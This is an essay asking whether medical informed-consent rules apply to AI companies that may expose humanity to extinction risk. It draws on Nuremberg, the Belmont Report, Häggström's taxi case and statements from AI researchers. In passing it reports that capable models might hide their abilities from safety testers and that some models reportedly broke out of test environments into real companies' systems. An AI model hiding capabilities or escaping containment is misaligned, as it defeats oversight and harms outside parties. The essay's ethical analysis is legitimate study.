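# Informed consent and the risk of human extinction: can people alive today agree to it for themselves and for those who come after?

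## What is informed consent, and what does it do?

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, understanding the proposal and able to refuse it. Doctors need it before they operate on a patient, and researchers need it before they experiment on a volunteer. Some critics of artificial intelligence now apply the same rule to companies building very powerful AI systems, arguing that these companies expose everyone alive, and people not yet born, to a risk of death that nobody agreed to bear. Whether the rule applies there depends on its purpose in medicine and on what a person's permission changes.

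In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Nir Eyal describes consent as one person agreeing to let another do a particular thing to her, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to a hernia repair has not agreed to have her appendix removed during the same operation. A substantial intervention in the body of a capable adult is ordinarily impermissible without her agreement, even if it would help her and all her doctors recommend it.

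### Where the rule came from

For most of the history of medicine, doctors did not work this way. An ancient Hippocratic text advised them to conceal most things from the patient. The modern rule grew out of a criminal trial that began in December 1946, when an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them physicians, for crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code*, several of the doctors argued in their defence that their experiments differed little from earlier American and German ones, and that no international law or informal statement separated legal experiments from illegal ones.

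*Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997), a history of the trial's medical ethics, describes the argument this set off. Defence lawyers pointed to malaria experiments on American prisoners. Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist testifying for the prosecution, replied that those were wrong too, because prisoners cannot volunteer. Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist also testifying for the prosecution, disagreed, saying that prisoners in a democracy could refuse without fear of punishment. Ivy presented American Medical Association principles that required consent, but conceded under cross-examination that the association had written them for the trial and that no written principles had existed before.

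The judges' verdict of 19 August 1947 included ten conditions for permissible experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." This condition requires legal capacity, a free choice without force, fraud or duress, and enough knowledge of the purpose, methods and hazards to decide sensibly. It also gives everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment a personal duty to check the quality of the consent. Shuster credits the judges with adding the subject's right to withdraw, which the prosecution's medical advisers had not proposed. Ivy had admitted that this right may not always exist; the malaria volunteers, for example, could not withdraw from an infection they already had.

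When Shuster wrote, fifty years after the Code, no country had adopted all of it as law, though the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 included its consent requirement. The Code did not stop abuses in the United States. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed untreated syphilis in 399 poor African American men at Tuskegee, Alabama. Its staff lied to the men about the study and withheld penicillin after doctors knew that it worked. Encyclopedia.com's article *The Belmont Report* lists this study alongside hepatitis experiments done on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook State School in New York without their parents' informed consent.

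After the press exposed such cases, Congress created a national commission on research ethics in 1974. Its Belmont Report, published in April 1979, is on the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) website as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commissioners based consent on respect for persons, which requires researchers to let capable people choose for themselves and to protect people who cannot. They said valid consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. They thought that a research volunteer may want to know considerably more about the risks than a patient who needs care, and that the duty to check that a subject has understood grows with the seriousness of the risk. Besides obtaining consent, researchers had to justify the risk and choose their subjects fairly. In a footnote, the commissioners declined to make any policy for "social experimentation".

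### One operation, with the conditions removed

Suppose a surgeon proposes to replace a woman's heart valve. He will have her drugged, open her chest and stop her heart. Her valid consent makes this treatment rather than assault.

If the patient is so delirious that she agrees to whatever anyone suggests, her agreement is not valid consent, because she lacks competence. The surgeon has to find someone entitled to decide for her or, in an emergency with nobody to ask, act on what she would probably want.

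A lucid patient's consent also fails if her surgeon, fearing she would refuse, doesn't tell her that she could die during the operation. She has agreed to a safer operation than the one he intends to perform. Withholding information material to the decision also invalidates consent legally, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent*, whether the patient sues for battery (touching without permission) or for negligence (careless treatment that causes damage).

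If a surgeon discloses every risk in technical language, the patient may nod along with no idea what she is authorizing. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats understanding as a separate requirement for consent, in addition to competence and free choice. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. It is harder to say how much people must understand to consent when the experts themselves do not know the risk.

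Pressure can also spoil consent, for example if the hospital threatens to cut off a patient's other care unless she signs. The Belmont Report distinguishes coercion, which works by threats, from undue influence, which works by excessive or improper rewards. Illness also puts pressure on a patient when the only alternative to surgery is an early death. But if having no decent alternative voided consent, nobody could consent to an unpleasant drug that would save their life. Some philosophers therefore hold that consent is involuntary only when the person making the offer has unfairly narrowed the options. Others think desperation also weakens consent.

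Finally, if she signs on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday, on the way to the operating theatre, the surgeon must stop. A signed contract to sell a car binds the seller, but medical consent gives a person continuing control, at least for as long as stopping is possible. In her case, that is until the surgeon removes the old valve, because stopping after that would kill her.

A misunderstanding can void a patient's permission without voiding her refusal. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because she has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct her. Medical practice still forbids the staff to restrain her and operate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes.

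### What permission changes

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this power "moral magic". She writes that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party", a line the legal scholar Kenneth Simons quotes in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. Readers could take this to mean that consent makes wrong acts right.

Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that this is too strong. On his account, valid consent cancels a duty owed to the person who gives it, so the act no longer wrongs that person, but duties to other people remain. If a woman lets her friend eat her salad, and the friend has promised a third person not to touch it, the friend still wrongs the third person by eating it. Burning a masterpiece may be wrong even if its owner permits it. The person who consented can still have a complaint too. If a patient agrees to either of two procedures,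 a surgeon who picks the one he believes is worse for her breaches his duty of care.

If Healey is right, the consent of a thousand people doesn't release anyone from a duty owed to another person who hasn't consented. So anyone who thinks a group can consent on behalf of its members needs a further argument.

Accounts of consent also differ on whether it removes the wrong at all. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, sorts the possible accounts into eight. On six of them, consent creates a real permission, but on the other two it only bars the person from complaining later about acts that may still be serious wrongs. The difference hardly matters for a hernia repair, but it could matter a good deal for a gamble with many lives, because on those two accounts the gamble might still be wrong even if everyone agreed to it.

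### Why require consent at all?

Philosophers have offered several justifications for requiring informed consent. These lead to the same conclusions about most medical operations, but they lead to different conclusions outside medicine because each is based on a different reason for asking people's permission.

The simplest justification is protection from harm. Patients usually care more about their own good than their doctors do, and they know things about their lives that the doctors don't. But the consent requirement still holds when a patient refuses what nearly everyone thinks best for her, and when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Outside medicine, protection from harm supports asking people for consent only where asking makes them safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives research on anonymized health records as a case where it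 might not, because the main danger is a data breach, which few patients could assess. Legal and technical safeguards may do more good there than consent forms. Someone could make the same argument about AI and prefer a competent regulator to asking everyone for consent.

Autonomy, the idea that people should govern their own lives, has been the dominant justification for informed consent since the 1970s. It explains the Jehovah's Witness much better, and it looks the most promising for anyone who wants to extend the rule, since a technology that could kill a person could end all of her plans. But people don't have a right to decide everything that affects their health. A patient who autonomously refuses to wait her turn for a kidney doesn't gain a claim to the next one. So the critic has to show that a person has the right to accept or refuse a given risk, and it isn't obvious how much autonomy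 adds to the argument after that.

The rule may also protect the body in particular. Examining a man's testicles without his consent is a grave violation, while studying a mole on his cheek from across the desk may be no violation at all, although the two interfere about equally with his plans. Risk from a distant laboratory doesn't touch anyone's body unless the harm occurs, so a rule about touching doesn't fit it well, even though the risk is not harmless.

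Other writers see consent as protection against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. The medical experiments prosecuted at Nuremberg and the Tuskegee syphilis study strongly support their view. But they struggle to explain why a doctor who has been completely honest should try again when her patient has misunderstood. Applied to a new technology, their reasoning would only require its makers to hide nothing and threaten nobody, not to get everyone's permission.

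Informed consent also helps maintain trust. People who expect doctors to lie to them or treat them by force will avoid doctors, and medicine depends on their cooperation. Any institution that needs public confidence has a similar reason to be open with people. But trust is probably only part of why consent matters, because a violation that never came to light would still wrong the patient without damaging anyone's trust.

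Eyal's entry covers three more justifications: self-ownership, personal integrity, and non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control. Political philosophers use non-domination far more than bioethicists do. Good oversight of the powerful might satisfy it without individual consent.

### The kinds of consent

A person gives explicit consent in words or by a clear act meant as permission. Implied consent, also called tacit consent, is consent that others infer from conduct, as when a patient holds out her arm to a nurse with a needle. Silence can also count as consent if everyone understands it that way, for example when the chair of a meeting proposes a date, asks for objections and hears none.

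Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give under stated conditions, though she has not given it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin dismissed it as "no consent at all". Simons disagrees, at least for the law of civil wrongs, and gives it a modest role where there was no good opportunity to ask. His example is a camper who lays a sleeping bag over a companion shivering in his sleep. Craswell (1992) recounts a different objection, which the legal philosopher Jules Coleman raised against the judge Richard Posner. Posner had argued that efficient legal rules are justified partly because rational people would consent to them. Coleman answered that if efficiency is the only reason to expect their consent, the imagined consent adds nothing to the case for the rules.

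Proxy consent is permission that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot decide. The Belmont Report calls for a proxy who understands the person's situation, will act in their interest, and can observe the research and withdraw them from it.

Subsequent consent is approval that the affected person gives after the act. The prospect of such approval carries little weight in medicine, where a surgeon may not override a patient's refusal even when confident that the patient will be glad later. Collective consent is permission that a group gives through a procedure such as a vote, and it binds members who disagreed. Hospitals do not decide by vote whether to operate on a competent adult, although some writers defend a family-centred approach, which they describe as Confucian, where relatives decide together.

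### Agreeing to a harm and agreeing to a risk

The heart patient agrees to the incision, which is certain, and to a risk of death, but not to death itself. If she dies despite flawless surgery, the surgeon has not wronged her. Simons analyses an arm-wrestling match in the same way. The players consent to the grabbing and bending and to a risk of injury, which is legally enough to rule out a claim if an arm breaks. The loser usually has not consented to the broken arm itself, except in the rare case of someone willing to accept injury as a certainty.

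Losing a gamble is therefore not in itself grounds for complaint. *The Assumption of Risk Argument* (Katz, 1990) asks why people who took other kinds of risk feel entitled to complain when a losing lottery player would not. Part of the answer may be that a lottery player knows how much she could lose. The Belmont commissioners observed that the phrase "small risk" conflates how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A patient who has been told only one of these does not know what she is accepting.

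The Nuremberg judges also limited the risks that a researcher could ask even a consenting volunteer to take. They ruled out experiments where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, "except, perhaps", those in which the physicians also serve as subjects.

Risk imposition means exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Suppose the surgeon hides the danger, operates, and everything goes perfectly. The patient is healthier than before, but he still seems to have done something to her that he had no right to do. Placani (2016) argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that deliberately imposing a risk on people who have not consented can both wrong them and harm them, a position she contrasts with those of Hurd and of the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. On her account, the imposition is wrong when, on the balance of reasons,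 the person ought not to have imposed the risk, so the lack of consent does not settle the matter.

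## What is the consent objection to building advanced AI?

As an argument, the consent objection to building advanced AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI developers expose everyone alive to a serious risk of death.
2. Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their informed consent is wrong.
3. The developers have not asked everyone alive for consent, and have not received it.
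4. So the developers are acting wrongly.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Hardly anyone disputes that the companies never asked for consent, although a defender might say that chatbot users have consented by using them.

The claim about risk mostly concerns superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work. Critics fear that developers will build one before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that are safe for people. The moral premise extends the medical rule from patients to everyone, and from touching a person's body to exposing her to a chance of harm. The word "serious" matters because every driver exposes pedestrians to a tiny risk of death without asking them, and few people think that makes driving wrong.

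### Four versions of the objection

Critics who say "we never consented" may be making any of four complaints.

The complaint closest to medicine is that each person has a right not to be put at serious risk of death without agreeing to it, and that the companies are violating this right for billions of people. If so, and if Healey is right about consent, the companies would still wrong even one person who refused, however many others agreed.

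A different complaint is that a project this large is for the public to decide on, and private companies have gone ahead without public authorisation. This complaint treats people as citizens with a share in the decision, so a fair vote could in principle settle it, even for those who lost. It also doesn't depend on a risk of death, since a project that would transform everybody's work and politics might need public authority even if it were perfectly safe.

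One form of the consent objection is that nobody understands superintelligence well enough to give informed consent to building it. Asking people for their consent would not solve this, though better science might.

Finally, human extinction would prevent all future generations from being born. They cannot agree to anything now, and no improvement in voting or science will change that.

If 90% of voters in a worldwide referendum supported building superintelligence, the result would largely answer the complaint about authorisation. A dissenter could still object that her neighbours had no right to risk her life. If the voters didn't know how large the risk was, the complaint about information would also remain, and people not yet born would have had no vote. Critics therefore have to specify their complaint before anyone can tell what the companies would have to do to answer it.

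### Häggström's taxi

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead is starting to lift for a ship, and the annoyed driver asks whether they should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström assumes any sane passenger would say no.

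He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a model called GPT-5. Both have a benign purpose, and in both cases the possible harm is far greater than the benefit they hope for. Häggström also finds three differences:

- The passenger knows the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model.
- Eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, although GPT-5 could also do far more good than saving five minutes.
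- The driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has. This seems right about permission but less clear for the other two. A risk of unknown size might be smaller than 1%, and larger benefits can justify larger risks. If a passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, jumping the bridge might be reasonable.

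Given this uncertainty, he argues that developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before releasing it. He doesn't think they can do this with their current safety tests. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use. A capable model might also hide its abilities from the testers, and the testers have to run a dangerous model to find out that it is dangerous.

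OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and more capable models, and no AI system has taken over the world. That is some evidence that the risk from those releases was low, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was entitled to take the risk, just as a patient's recovery doesn't excuse a surgeon who hid the danger from her.

Häggström would not object to an extinction risk of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, which is far smaller than the risk of crossing a street. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average. He takes that figure seriously, but he is wary of settling the question by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He declines to name his own "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

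He also warns against applying any such limit to one release at a time, because the risks add up. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly under 50%. He leaves future generations out of the argument because he thinks the danger to people alive now is enough to make the case.

Häggström finds one precedent in the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some of the project's physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, though their report still called further work on it "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test in secret, so nobody outside it could have agreed or refused.

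### His retreat to democratic consent

Häggström concludes that the medical notion of informed consent doesn't suit engineering projects on the scale of advanced AI. He says that it seems at first glance immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. But he accepts an argument from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that giving everyone a right to refuse would prohibit any project affecting many people, while anything weaker would not deserve to be called informed consent.

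He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He expects advanced AI to upend the labour market and transform the rest of society even if everything goes well, and he thinks that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone. That consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

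This is a large change, and the taxi case no longer supports his final position. If three people in the car voted to jump and the fourth refused, most of us would think the driver should stop. The case is persuasive because it relies on each passenger's right to refuse, which Häggström gives up. The democratic version needs a different comparison, perhaps a town voting on whether to build a dam above its own houses. Häggström would also need to explain why the majority may risk the lives of the people who voted against, and he doesn't.

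Someone who thought consent was irrelevant could still accept his overall argument, though. He calls the companies' conduct morally impermissible mainly because the risk is high and they cannot give meaningful guarantees that their systems won't kill everyone. It is also unclear what he would say if well-informed voters chose to accept a 20% chance of extinction.

### Who else presses the objection

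Altman himself once voiced the complaint about authorisation. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. If he were an outsider, he said, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" The philosopher and historian Émile Torres quotes this in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, 2026) and says that OpenAI never carried out the plan.

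Torres argues that AI companies have released their products without the public's permission while predicting that AI may destroy the world, and calls this tyranny. Torres believes the public would probably vote to end the enterprise if it could, and cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But the survey doesn't establish how people would vote, because a person can be worried about a technology and still vote to regulate it or leave it alone.

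Torres also imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing a new compound that, by its chief executive's own estimate, might explode and kill everyone in North America. Torres expects that the authorities would rush to arrest the executive. The example works well because the explosion could kill people who never bought the fertilizer. Another of Torres's examples, a burger chain whose food might kill everyone who eats it, works less well because people could avoid the danger by not buying the burgers.

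Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made a similar complaint in a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). Speaking of the future that AI companies are building, he said that "we didn't consent to have six people make that decision" for eight billion. Steven Boykey Sidley quotes him at more length in a Daily Maverick column. According to Harris, the leaders of the top AI labs say they believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take the bet. "Did they ask us?" he says, and then asks whether eight billion people even know that the leaders believe this. His complaint is therefore also that the companies haven't told people enough to decide. Sidley wants to put the matter to a vote, but admits that he has no idea what the question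 on the ballot would be.

The British computer scientist Stuart Russell put the objection more personally on The Diary Of A CEO, comparing AI companies to intruders who come into our houses "without our permission" and hold a gun to our children's heads. This is a complaint about individual rights, since no vote by the neighbours would excuse the intruder. But at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he blamed governments, saying that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is a total dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026). Governments could have a duty to stop the companies whether or not the companies had asked anyone's permission.

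Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, argues that nobody can give informed consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Some critics combine several of these complaints. In 2025, more than 800 public figures, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. One signatory explains in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, that the prohibition would last until there was both widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. A popular vote would therefore not be enough if scientists still thought the project unsafe.

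### What developers have said about the risk

The premise that developers are exposing everyone to a serious risk gets much of its support from the developers' own statements:

| Speaker | Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10% to 25% | Häggström |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" | Häggström |
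| Dario Amodei | Undated | 25% | Truthdig |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Undated | 20% | Truthdig |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | Undated | "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible" | Truthdig |

In September 2026 two current employees of Anthropic added to these. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives say so privately but use milder words with the press. He was reporting what others believe and gave no probability.

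Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, gave no figure, but wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was speaking for himself, not for the company.

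Hubinger added, according to TheWrap, that he thinks the risk from present models is low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their own successors. If he is right, the consent objection applies less to the chatbots now on sale than to the companies' decision to keep building more advanced AI, and anyone seeking the public's consent would have to ask before the dangerous system existed.

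Coxon's own complaint was about authorisation. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him calling the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). He told Axios, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors but feared that it would as the pressure grew.

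These figures are personal judgements, and they don't all describe the same event. Hubinger's covers ten years, the sources give no period for Amodei's or Musk's, and Marks's phrase includes outcomes other than extinction. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the more specific figure should have been no higher than the general one. Answers to such questions probably depend a good deal on the wording.

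Still, the statements make it awkward for these companies to dismiss the objection. An executive who has put the chance of catastrophe at 25% can't easily claim that the risk is imaginary.

### What remains if the sceptics are right?

Sceptics about extinction deny the premise that developers are exposing everyone to a serious risk of death. Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, describes the two most common denials. Some think that machines more capable than humans are impossible, often because language models only predict the next word. He answers that human intelligence also comes from simple parts, since a brain consists of atoms. Others think that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be too moral to hurt us. He answers that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals, and that a system can know all about human values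 without sharing them. These replies show that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but not whether anyone will build one soon or how likely it is to kill people.

Other sceptics distrust the people giving the warnings. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes claims like Altman's and Musk's as "politics masked as predictions", and points out that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Critics quoted by Axios say that the companies want higher valuations and regulation that would protect them from competitors. Coxon, at least, had little to gain in this way. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. His sacrifice is not evidence about the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who still work there, but people with an interest in a claim can still be right about it.

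A person who doubts that AI will cause extinction can still hold much of the consent objection. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and threaten human existence. He is still furious with Anthropic because its staff say they are building something that could kill everyone, and the company keeps building it.

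His anger makes sense even if the danger is imaginary. Suppose a man points a revolver at a stranger, believing that one chamber in ten is loaded, and pulls the trigger. If the gun could never have fired, the stranger was in no danger, but the man still behaved appallingly. But this charge is narrower than the original objection. The man is at fault for what he was willing to do, so the charge applies only to developers who believe in the danger, and not to any who sincerely agree with Newport about extinction.

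Newport also thinks that AI agents can do a lot of harm without being superintelligent, especially when companies give them hacking tools and let them run unsupervised for days. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had recently broken out of test environments and into the systems of real companies, which hadn't agreed to be part of an experiment. But a break-in is much less harmful than extinction, and the usual remedies, such as lawsuits and safety rules, are still available afterward.

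The complaint about authorisation holds up best for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because it never depended on that risk. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in *The Indian Express* about Coxon's resignation, ask who "determines the risks society must accept", and they are as concerned about private control of public infrastructure as about rogue machines. A sceptic about extinction can share the concern about private control. But earlier inventions such as electricity and the internet also changed how everyone lived without a vote, so anyone who makes this complaint without appealing to extinction has to explain why AI should need permission when those inventions did not. Sidley's explanation is that regulators can measure the harm done by a poison or an unsafe factory, but nobody can trace how an AI system has shifted a citizen's opinions.

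The complaint about each person's right to life depends much more on the size of the risk, as does the complaint on behalf of people not yet born, at least where the worry is extinction. A sceptic needs to be very confident to dismiss these complaints entirely. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive this decade, or who thinks Hubinger's 10% is far too high, could still believe there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone, which for eight billion people means eight million deaths on average.

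## Does medical ethics require consent from everyone a project endangers?

AI companies learn a lot about their models by releasing them and watching what happens. Some critics conclude that AI development is an experiment on the public and should follow the rules for medical experiments, including consent. Those rules require consent from subjects, the people researchers experiment on. They require it much less often from bystanders, people whom the research endangers but who are neither subjects nor patients.

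### Engineering as an experiment on society

The comparison between technology and human experiments predates the AI industry. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that engineering is a kind of social experiment. Fisher and Lightner (2009), in *Entering the Social Experiment*, quote the pair's reason for bringing in informed consent: "the experiment is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects." Martin and Schinzinger want engineers to advise the public as a responsible doctor advises a patient about a drug's side effects, and to respect people's right to decide whether to take part.

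An engineer often can't identify everyone her product will affect. For such cases, Martin and Schinzinger accept a kind of proxy consent. Engineers must spread the information a rational person would need, in terms people can understand, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure must consent on their behalf.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, doubts that this works. Medical researchers usually know what a drug might do, even if they can't say how often, but the information a rational person would need about a new technology may not exist. Martin and Schinzinger also leave it unclear whether the representatives must be unanimous. If they must, one of them could block a technology however much good it would do. If a majority is enough, van de Poel doubts that the result is still informed consent. He thinks this problem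 arises because a patient usually bears the risks of her treatment alone, while a reactor meltdown endangers a whole region.

Other writers have applied the idea to particular technologies. In 2003 Daniel Sarewitz and Edward Woodhouse described nanotechnology as "a clinical trial" that technologists were conducting on society. Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), calls generative AI an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". She writes that software companies now keep their products in permanent trial versions and observe users in real time. The results so far include students cheating in exams and lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases. She wants regulators to widen their definition of an experiment to cover this practice, and to hold somebody accountable for it.

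Mollen's (2023) comparison is strongest where people can't leave. She looks at homes that companies fill with sensors to test new devices on the residents. Residents who withdraw from the study lose their homes, which Mollen thinks conflicts with a research subject's right to withdraw. Anyone who wanted to withdraw from an experiment on all of humanity would be even worse off, because they would have nowhere to move.

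Still, "experiment" can mean trying something without knowing how it will turn out. The philosopher John Dewey used the word that way when he called new government policies experiments, and hardly anyone thinks a finance minister needs each taxpayer's consent before changing a tax. In research ethics, the word has a narrower meaning. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by a committee that advises the US health secretary, describes research under the federal rules as a systematic investigation aimed at generalizable knowledge. A company that shows two versions of a chatbot to different users and compares the effects may be doing something close to that, but building a superintelligence to sell its services is mostly not research in this sense.

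It would be odd, though, to settle a moral question by the definition of an experiment, since a project that kills people is no better if nobody learns from it. Even if AI development fully meets that definition, the critic still has to show that everyone it endangers is owed the same treatment as a research subject.

### Subjects and bystanders

Suppose a woman signs a consent form to join a trial of a vaccine against a contagious disease. Her husband could catch the disease from her, but he signs nothing. According to SACHRP, US regulations contain almost nothing about people in his position, beyond requiring the boards that approve such trials to consider fetuses and newborns and to have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". The bioethicist Steel (2026) writes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that there is no specific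 limit on the risk researchers may impose on him and no requirement to ask him.

Medical research can seriously endanger people who are not its subjects. Starting in 1975, the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably contracted syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study.

Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, defends treating bystanders differently from subjects because researchers use only the subjects as a means of getting results. The vaccine trial can't happen without volunteers, but it would go just as well if the husband lived in another city. Walen concludes that researchers can more often proceed without consent from bystanders than from subjects, even when the risks to both are similarly substantial, but not that they never need bystanders' consent.

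Steel cites an objection from Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds it hard to reconcile this difference in protection with the idea that the two people matter equally. The husband's illness would be as bad as his wife's, and she, unlike him, had a chance to say no. Walen's distinction explains why a volunteer may refuse even a very safe trial, because nobody may use her without her agreement. It is less convincing as a reason for exposing her husband to grave danger.

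One way to treat participants and outsiders equally would be to ask everyone for consent, but Steel thinks this would make research impossible. Nearly every trial affects outsiders somehow, even if it only makes parking near the clinic harder, and researchers normally need participants' consent even for minor burdens. If outsiders had the same rights, any one of them could stop a trial by refusing consent or withdrawing it partway through.

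SACHRP instead wants review boards to identify and reduce risks to bystanders when these exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. A panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) went further when researchers proposed deliberately infecting volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The virus can spread through sex and harm a fetus. *NIH Ethics Panel Vetoes Zika Human Infection Trials* reports that the panel considered such risks to outsiders reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to near zero, because outsiders generally can't know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. Panel members writing for The Hastings Center explain that such a trial could be justifiable in principle, but that they opposed it at the time because it wasn't clear that it would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the danger.

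One way to get the risk that low is to keep volunteers in a closed ward until they are no longer contagious. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* points out that this is a considerable burden on the volunteers, but they can agree to it, and then there is no need to ask the neighbours for consent. AI developers try something similar when they test models in sealed computer environments, although Marks pointed out that some models have already broken out of them.

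### Making viruses more dangerous

Some scientists alter viruses in the laboratory to learn how a pandemic might begin. Two teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, report that American laboratories at the relevant safety level have at least two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, a programme of ten laboratories running for ten years has a nearly 20% chance of infecting at least one worker. They cite an estimate of at least 10% for the chance that one such infection spreads widely, and simple models that give anything from 5% to 60%. At 10%, the whole programme has a nearly 2% chance of causing a large outbreak. The H1N1 flu that circulated from 1977 to 2009 probably came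 from a laboratory accident.

Lipsitch and Galvani appeal to two conditions of the Nuremberg Code. The risk of an experiment must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and the experiment must promise results that other methods can't provide. One objection is that the Nuremberg judges were writing about experiments on human subjects, and a person who catches an escaped virus isn't one. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors concede that the Code was meant for such experiments, but argue that the ethical reasons behind conditions like these apply to risky research in general.

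This seems right for those two conditions. If a researcher may not risk a volunteer's life for something trivial, or for something she could learn safely, it is hard to see why she may risk a stranger's. The Code's demand for consent is harder to extend to strangers. If Walen is right, that demand exists largely because researchers use their subjects, and they don't use the people who would die in a pandemic.

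Nobody asks those people for their consent. When Lipsitch and Galvani wrote, the US health department instead weighed the risks and benefits before funding this kind of flu research, and required that there be no safer way to answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani think this comparison is too narrow, and that funders should ask whether safer research could bring the same benefit to public health, even by answering a different question. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, makes a similar criticism of a later version of the policy. By the same reasoning, a company that defends superintelligence by pointing to the diseases it might cure would have to show that less dangerous AI systems couldn't help cure them.

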